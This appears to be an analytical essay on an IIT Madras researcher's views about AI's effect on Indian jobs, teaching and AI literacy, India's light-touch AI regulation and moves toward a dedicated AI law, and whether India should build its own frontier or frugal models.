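The white paper argues that AI rarely replaces a whole job and more often takes over some of its tasks. In some jobs AI takes over so many tasks that the human mostly checks its work, while in others the human still does the main work and uses AI as a tool. The researchers drew on evidence from call centres, manufacturing, small businesses, sanitation, finance, law and software engineering. They concluded that every job in their sample "has had to be reimagined", as quoted in IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026).

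This fits Ravindran's view that programming will change and survive. But the white paper also explains how a job can survive even if newcomers can no longer enter it. Junior roles have served as "an apprenticeship", as quoted in WebIndia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026). Each routine task has little value by itself, but together they teach the judgement a senior worker needs. Examples include resetting passwords, checking simple contracts and writing standard code, according to Deshmukh's *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘* (2026), a Japanese summary of The Hindu's report. If AI does all these tasks, new recruits have nothing to practise on.

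One remedy is to have juniors supervise the AI and correct its mistakes. The white paper leaves open whether companies will redesign jobs this way or simply hire fewer juniors. Another difficulty is that correcting mistakes takes judgement that juniors don't have yet. Ravindran wants colleges to teach students to structure programs and lead projects. That would help, but it is hard to learn to lead a project without having worked on one.

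The drop in hiring of beginners should trouble him more than most people, because he thinks AI is not ready to act alone. If he is right, companies will need experienced people to check it for a long time, and they are now hiring fewer of the beginners who would become those people. Each company saves money by leaving the training to others, so the market is unlikely to solve the problem on its own. The white paper recommends that India keep encouraging AI adoption, invest in research on the Indian labour market, and combine adoption with training and other structured ways to move workers into new roles.

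The white paper does not measure how common any of this is. It presents its framework as hypotheses to test, and jobs that AI has already changed can't show how many others it has left alone. The paper also acknowledges that it has little evidence on pay, stress and surveillance. Automation has created jobs such as robot operator and "AI escalation specialist", who takes over cases the software can't handle, but existing surveys do not show whether these are steady jobs or piecework. It is also unclear which of the two the new occupations Ravindran hopes for would be.

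### Job losses as a safety issue

In December, Ravindran used "job displacement" to mean jobs moving from one sector to another, with some losses. When he spoke to Singh in June 2026, he used it to mean people leaving a role that AI then mostly performs, and he considered this part of the conversation about trust and safety.

His reason was that the AI might do the work badly. The white paper supports him with its finding that some employers changed jobs again to repair service quality after an earlier attempt at automation had failed. But his objection applies only while AI is unreliable. If a system could run a call centre safely, the staff would still be out of work, and Ravindran would need a different argument, about incomes or fairness, which he has not made in these interviews.

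He also told Singh that nobody can judge how job profiles will change in a country without knowing how people there use AI, since it spreads faster in some sectors than in others. He therefore welcomed AI companies' promise at the Delhi summit to publish usage figures. The figures would be useful, but they would show where people use AI, not whom a company decided against hiring. To infer the effect on hiring from usage, researchers need to know which tasks make up which Indian jobs. ICPP's *India's jobs in transition*, a report from Ashoka University, points out that India has no equivalent of O*NET, the American survey that records the tasks and skills in each occupation.

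### Teaching and AI literacy

Ravindran thinks his own profession, teaching, is among the most exposed to AI. "My job is the one that is severely under threat today!" he told Warrier, because children can ask an AI model about any subject and may not need a teacher. He expected teaching as a whole to "change drastically".

The essay in The Week shows what he hopes for. The farmer's children learn from a personal tutor, a device that makes up each lesson as it goes along, based on how the child did in recent sessions and how alert and engaged the child is that day. A parent or an expert occasionally reviews the classes. Kumar and Narayanan describe a more cautious arrangement, in which AI analyses each pupil's strengths and weaknesses and drafts lesson plans, but a teacher does the teaching. Their version seems to fit Ravindran's other views better. He worries about what emotional dependence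 on AI will do to children, and a tutor that adapts to a child's mood every day could easily encourage it.

He is relaxed about students using AI. He said their emails asking him for internships have improved a great deal, and he did not think this was bad: "If you have a tool, you use it." He compared it to moving from a fountain pen to a keyboard. The comparison is a little too simple, because AI can also compose the email. Professors read these requests partly to judge how well a student thinks and writes, and a polished email is now weaker evidence of that. The same problem affects any coursework that students do at home.

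Degrees may also be losing some value for other reasons. ICPP finds that the extra pay from education has been declining in India, and concludes that more credentials will not be enough. It wants workers to have skills they can take from one employer to another, and those in exposed occupations to be able to use AI tools. Kumar and Narayanan similarly want vocational and on-the-job training alongside college. India has about 371 million people aged 15 to 29, according to Outlook India's *The Transformer*, so elite institutions like IIT Madras can teach only a tiny share of them.

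AI literacy, in the sense of knowing when not to trust AI, matters a great deal in the future Ravindran describes. There, a village farmer makes the final decision about his crops and a parent checks the lessons. The farmer probably knows his fields well enough to notice bad advice, but a parent who left school early may not be able to tell that a fluent physics lesson is wrong, so an expert would have to check it. Remote villages would therefore probably still need someone to train and pay teachers.

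## How does he want India to regulate AI and build its own?

Ravindran wants India to adopt AI widely under light rules, relying mostly on voluntary commitments at first. He has usually favoured spending public money on bringing existing AI to more people rather than on building a rival to ChatGPT. In June 2026, though, he said India should also try to join the countries that make the most capable models.

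### Where he wanted firmer rules in 2023

Nair interviewed him for Scroll in March 2023 about how to regulate AI without hobbling innovation, and he has been answering versions of that question since. Judging by the interview's web address, which an editor presumably worded, he already considered facial recognition in policing a bad idea where errors have serious consequences. His concern is reasonable, because a system that wrongly flags one innocent face in a thousand would give the police 100 false suspects a day at a railway station with 100,000 daily passengers.

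He also asked for firmer law on medical data in the BioSpectrum interview of October 2023, available as MedTech Spectrum's *Laws pertaining to protection of health data*. Speaking to the magazine at a healthcare conference in Chennai that August, he said that laws on health data and informed consent "have to be enforced at a faster rate", and he wanted mandates to make hospitals adopt electronic health records. He also said that India does not have as much good medical data as people assume.

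In that interview, he wanted rules partly because they would make AI more useful. He hoped that chatbots in Indian languages would give villagers a first point of contact with a doctor, and that hospitals would use generative AI to summarise patients' notes, with a person checking the result. Such tools need accurate records, and patients have more reason to share theirs if the law protects them. He had asked for enforcement, but Mint (2025) noted in November that the government had yet to implement its 2023 data protection act.

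In April 2023, the government told Parliament that it was not considering an AI law, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But in March 2024, the IT ministry abruptly told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models. It dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after an industry backlash (Pattanaik 2026, *From Guidelines to Law*). An article from Ravindran's centre, CeRAI's *beyond the ai advisory*, argued that if the order applied only to social media platforms, it would miss the unfairness that can arise while developers are building a model. Ravindran's subcommittee was already at work by then, and it chose a much gentler approach.

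### Why the guidelines rely on voluntary commitments

Ravindran told Singh in June 2026 that the national guidelines are "as much about enablement as they are about regulation". By enablement he means things like training people and providing computing power.

Creative First, a website for the film industry, gives examples of the existing laws the committee relied on. The Information Technology Act and the new criminal code have provisions that could apply to malicious deepfakes, and the data protection act requires companies to get consent before training AI on someone's personal data.

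Singh described the guidelines as "techno-legal", and Ravindran partly corrected her, saying that building compliance into the technology was only one part of them. *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, from iSPIRT, a think tank for the Indian software industry, argues for relying on this approach more heavily. It says that India has 1.4 billion people and far too few judges and auditors to check what AI companies claim, so the checking has to be built into the technology. Cryptography would stop developers from training on data they have no permission to use, and logs that nobody can alter would make it possible to check later whether a company had kept to the rules.

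Ravindran objects that "the technology is not there yet". For now, he said, India has to think about self-regulation, voluntary commitments and ways of reporting incidents. He is probably right about the technology. A program can check whether someone consented to the use of their data, but it is much harder to write one that can tell whether a bank refused a loan unfairly.

But iSPIRT's point about auditors is then a problem for him. If India has neither the technology to enforce the rules nor the people to inspect companies, it can't reliably tell whether companies are keeping their voluntary commitments, and it has to depend heavily on the incident reports.

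### Advice for other countries

Ravindran's summit working group used the Indian guidelines as a starting point for its guidance note, which 22 countries endorsed. The note lists issues that a national AI policy should address, including computing power, skills and safety, and leaves each country to decide what to do about them. Ravindran described the Indian guidelines as one example of how a country might turn the note into its own policy.

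He told Singh that the group went no further because countries differ too much in culture and circumstances for a single policy to suit them all. He also said that if the group had made the note prescriptive, "almost none of the countries that supported it would have done so".

The first reason is stronger for some rules than for others. Countries can reasonably disagree about what a chatbot may say about religion, but software that finds security flaws works the same way in Brazil as in Japan. The second reason is realistic, but it means we can learn little from the 22 endorsements about what those governments are prepared to do. Pattanaik cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found in 2026 that most countries in the Global South have only non-binding frameworks. Another non-binding document may help them write better policies, but it cannot make anyone accountable for a harm.

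The group's other product, the Trusted AI Commons, should be more directly useful. A health ministry that wants to use a foreign model in its clinics may have no way to test whether the model works in the local language or with the clinics' patchy records. The Commons would collect such tests, along with datasets and advice on using AI where money or data is short. Ravindran said that India would host it and that the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, had agreed to direct users to its contents.

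Ravindran acknowledged that the Commons had not received enough money to develop anything itself. It will begin by making other people's work easier to find, and he hopes the gaps it reveals will attract research funding later. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea, which requires little from them at this stage. When Singh asked what the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, should do differently, Ravindran called for more actionable outcomes and a broader commitment of resources.

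He thinks companies will cooperate on testing because they have done so before. He cited MLCommons, an organisation that leading AI companies fund to maintain common tests for their models. It is now working on languages that existing tests neglect. MLCommons shows that rivals can agree on how to measure a model, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept an unwelcome result, since a shared test does not oblige a company to hold back a model that fails it.

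### The case for checking AI before people use it

The most serious objection to the Indian approach is that nobody has to assess an AI system before using it. Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) gives the example of a government food programme for about 47 million pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children, which began identifying recipients by facial recognition in July 2025. The system compared women's faces with identity photographs that were often years old, and failed to recognise some women whose appearance had changed through pregnancy, illness or age. By the end of the year, almost half of the people entitled to food had not received it. Global Voices blames the face scans for the whole shortfall, though some of it may have had other causes.

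A trial with a few hundred mothers would probably have revealed the problem. Ravindran's 2023 objection to facial recognition in policing applies here, because the errors harmed people who could not easily contest them. The programme introduced the scans four months before the guidelines came out, so the guidelines did not cause the failure, but they would not have required a trial either.

Like the critics, Ravindran fears rushed deployment, as he told Warrier in September 2026, and in 2023 he wanted regulators to require performance guarantees. But he hasn't explained in these interviews why voluntary commitments would slow down an organisation in a rush. A ministry that wants quick results, or a start-up running out of money, has good reason to skip a test if nobody requires it.

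Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, is more open to self-regulation, but only under certain conditions. One is competition, so that customers can leave a company that behaves badly. She points to a study by India's competition regulator that found a handful of large companies dominate several levels of the country's AI industry. She also wants independent audits and a clear way for people to get redress. The guidelines let whoever deploys a system decide how to handle complaints about it.

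Malhotra argues that voluntary promises have limited effect, citing MIT Technology Review's 2024 assessment of AI companies' pledges to the White House. The magazine found progress on technical measures such as watermarking and on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It found much less on consumer protection or the use of personal data without consent, so companies seem to neglect promises that would lose them business, even as they keep those that suit their engineers.

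Malhotra's most practical proposal is to make incident reports compulsory and public. Ravindran's reasoning supports it. He valued the AI companies' promise at the summit to publish usage figures because, as he told Singh, you can't know which problems to worry about until you measure them. If reporting were voluntary, the companies with the worst incidents would have the most reason to keep quiet, so the data would be least reliable for the incidents India most needs to know about.

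The research and advocacy group IT for Change objects more broadly to light regulation. Speakers in its *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* argue that India's "market-first" approach has let technology companies build "surveillance empires" without safeguards. The state is also building extensive surveillance of its own, which a voluntary code for companies would not cover. Global Voices reports that Delhi Police watched the city with more than 4,000 AI-enabled cameras during the February summit, where Ravindran presented his group's work on safe and trusted AI. The cameras compared faces with databases that included repeat protesters.

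### Does India need a separate AI law?

In November 2025, Mint wrote that the guidelines' results would show whether India needed a dedicated law. Less than six months later, in late April 2026, the government's new AI Governance and Economic Group was already preparing to press for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including the developers of large language models and chatbots, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Ravindran had joined the expert committee that advises the group, so he can also give his views in private.

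On 3 July S Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He told reporters that existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). In February the government had already gone beyond voluntary measures by giving platforms three hours to remove AI-generated content that a court or competent authority had flagged.

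Then, on 8 October, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month that would form the foundation of a techno-legal framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" and now required legislation, the newspaper reported in *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The consultation paper had still not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

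In September, before the minister's announcements, Ravindran told Warrier that governments can provide "legal guardrails, clear liability directions", but that companies have to work on the technology to impose them. He could equally have meant a new law or amendments to the old ones. His comment also matches what he had said about the techno-legal approach in June. If the technology still isn't ready, the minister's framework will need some other means of enforcement, at least at first.

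Clear liability would answer part of the critics' case. A hospital that knows it must compensate patients misdiagnosed by an AI system has a reason to test the system first, even if no inspector demands it. The threat of lawsuits works less well when the victims are poor and the sums are small, because few of them will sue. It also leaves out the state. Ravindran wanted governments to set the rules and companies to build them into their systems, but governments can also use AI themselves.

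Pattanaik's main example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system in the state of Telangana had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The system dropped thousands of families in this way, and they had to prove that they were poor. Pattanaik wants a law that holds the state to the same standard as business, and worries that rules issued by a single ministry are as easy to reverse as the order of March 2024 was. He seems right on both points, since the people most exposed to a bad government system often cannot get the service elsewhere.

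### Should India build its own frontier model?

Ravindran bases his advice on spending on China's example. In September 2025, Jacob asked him when India would have its own DeepSeek. He answered that the Chinese government had begun investing over a decade earlier. At least 50 Chinese organisations could have done something similar, he said, so DeepSeek was the product of "a whole ecosystem", not a lone genius. He said India was only now starting, but could learn from others' mistakes.

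Ravindran wanted India to start by getting AI into people's hands, not by producing the next ChatGPT. He told Jacob that the focus should be on this "AI penetration", which does not require the most expensive chips or a power plant. He said India should look for its own "leapfrog moment", a way to skip some of the stages that others went through. It needed its own datasets and tokenizers (the software that cuts text into pieces for a model to process), a system for training models and "perhaps our own models". Tokenizers designed mainly for English often cut Indian languages into many more pieces, which makes models slower and more expensive to run in those languages, so this work would be worthwhile even if India never built a frontier model.

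In December he applied the same thinking to schools. He thought 95% of the capability needed to help every student already existed, so he told Warrier that the money should go into engineering and "last-mile connectivity", the final step of reaching the user. More powerful AI was "probably not the place where we should be investing". His figure is a guess, but his priority makes sense for a poor country, because a slightly better AI tutor can't help a child whose school has no working connection.

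Many others in India agree with him. ANI's *India's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that speakers at a Delhi conference in June wanted India to build specialised products cheaply rather than compete to build foundation models. In October, analysts said in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) that wider adoption and its consequences were the more immediate concern for India, since it was not developing the most advanced AI.

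By June, however, Ravindran was also worried about models that could find and exploit software flaws. The companies that made the most capable ones were restricting access to them. He said it was unclear whether Indian models could do this, "because we did not focus on this at the beginning". When Singh asked what a fairer arrangement would look like, Ravindran said that a country of India's size should "try to join those two countries if at all possible", presumably meaning the United States and China.

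This is hard to reconcile with the advice he gave in December. He told Warrier then that companies trying to reach superintelligence needed enormous investment because current technology was inefficient, and he doubted that the result would be worth it. Joining the leaders would require much of that investment. The IndiaAI Mission's budget, a little over a billion dollars, has to cover much more than models. If India needed a decade of preparation, as China did, it would also not catch up until the mid-2030s.

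In December Ravindran was asking how AI could improve people's lives, while in June he was asking how India could defend itself if others controlled a dangerous technology. A country can sensibly pay for a capability that earns no profit, as it does for an army. But he has not said how much India should take from schools and clinics to pay for this one, so his advice is of little help in setting a budget.

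He also had a cheaper suggestion, to use access to India's large market as leverage. He thought governments probably decided much of who could use the strongest models, so India would have to negotiate with other countries as well as companies. Krishnan gave this some support a month later. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports him saying that the United States was now regulating access to certain frontier models. Ravindran admitted he was "a little lost" in international politics and did not have a good answer.

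The weakness of this plan is that a threat to close a market works only if the country can manage without the product. The more clinics and schools depend on American models, the harder it would be for India to shut those models out. Ravindran's success in spreading AI would therefore weaken his bargaining position, unless India had its own models to fall back on. These would only need to be good enough to keep the clinics running, not the best in the world.

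Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, goes further and warns that dependence on foreign models could make India a "digital colony", in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He has a commercial interest in this warning because Sarvam sells an alternative. Sarvam, which has preferential access to computing chips through government support, also announced that it would run other developers' open-weight models, including several Chinese ones, for customers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, argue that the fault lies less with Sarvam than with a policy of backing selected champions without building an industry around them. Ravindran made a similar point about DeepSeek. If he is right that China succeeded because dozens of organisations were capable of it, the small number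 of Indian organisations that could use the chips well is a bigger concern than which company gets them.

### Frugal AI

In November 2026, CeRAI and the Wadhwani School, both of which Ravindran heads, published a white paper called *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot ‘Frugal AI’ Model For India* (2026) reports that the researchers want India to stop relying too heavily on large models and develop smaller, specialised ones that work in many languages, to get the most public value from the least computing power, energy and money. V. Kamakoti, the director of IIT Madras, released the paper at a conference on AI governance. Heading the two bodies does not make Ravindran the paper's author, so its proposals should not be taken as his own words.

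They do fit what he said in September and December 2025. A small model that answers farmers' questions in Tamil may be cheap enough to run in every district, and its makers can test it thoroughly because it has only one task. But the saving depends on how many tasks need a model. Fifty specialised models need fifty sets of data and regular updates, and a single general model may be cheaper if its price keeps falling.

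Frugal models also do little to solve the security problem that Ravindran raised in June. A district hospital's software will have flaws whether its chatbot runs on a large model or a small one, and attackers will look for them with the strongest models they can get. India would still need access to comparable models to find those flaws first.
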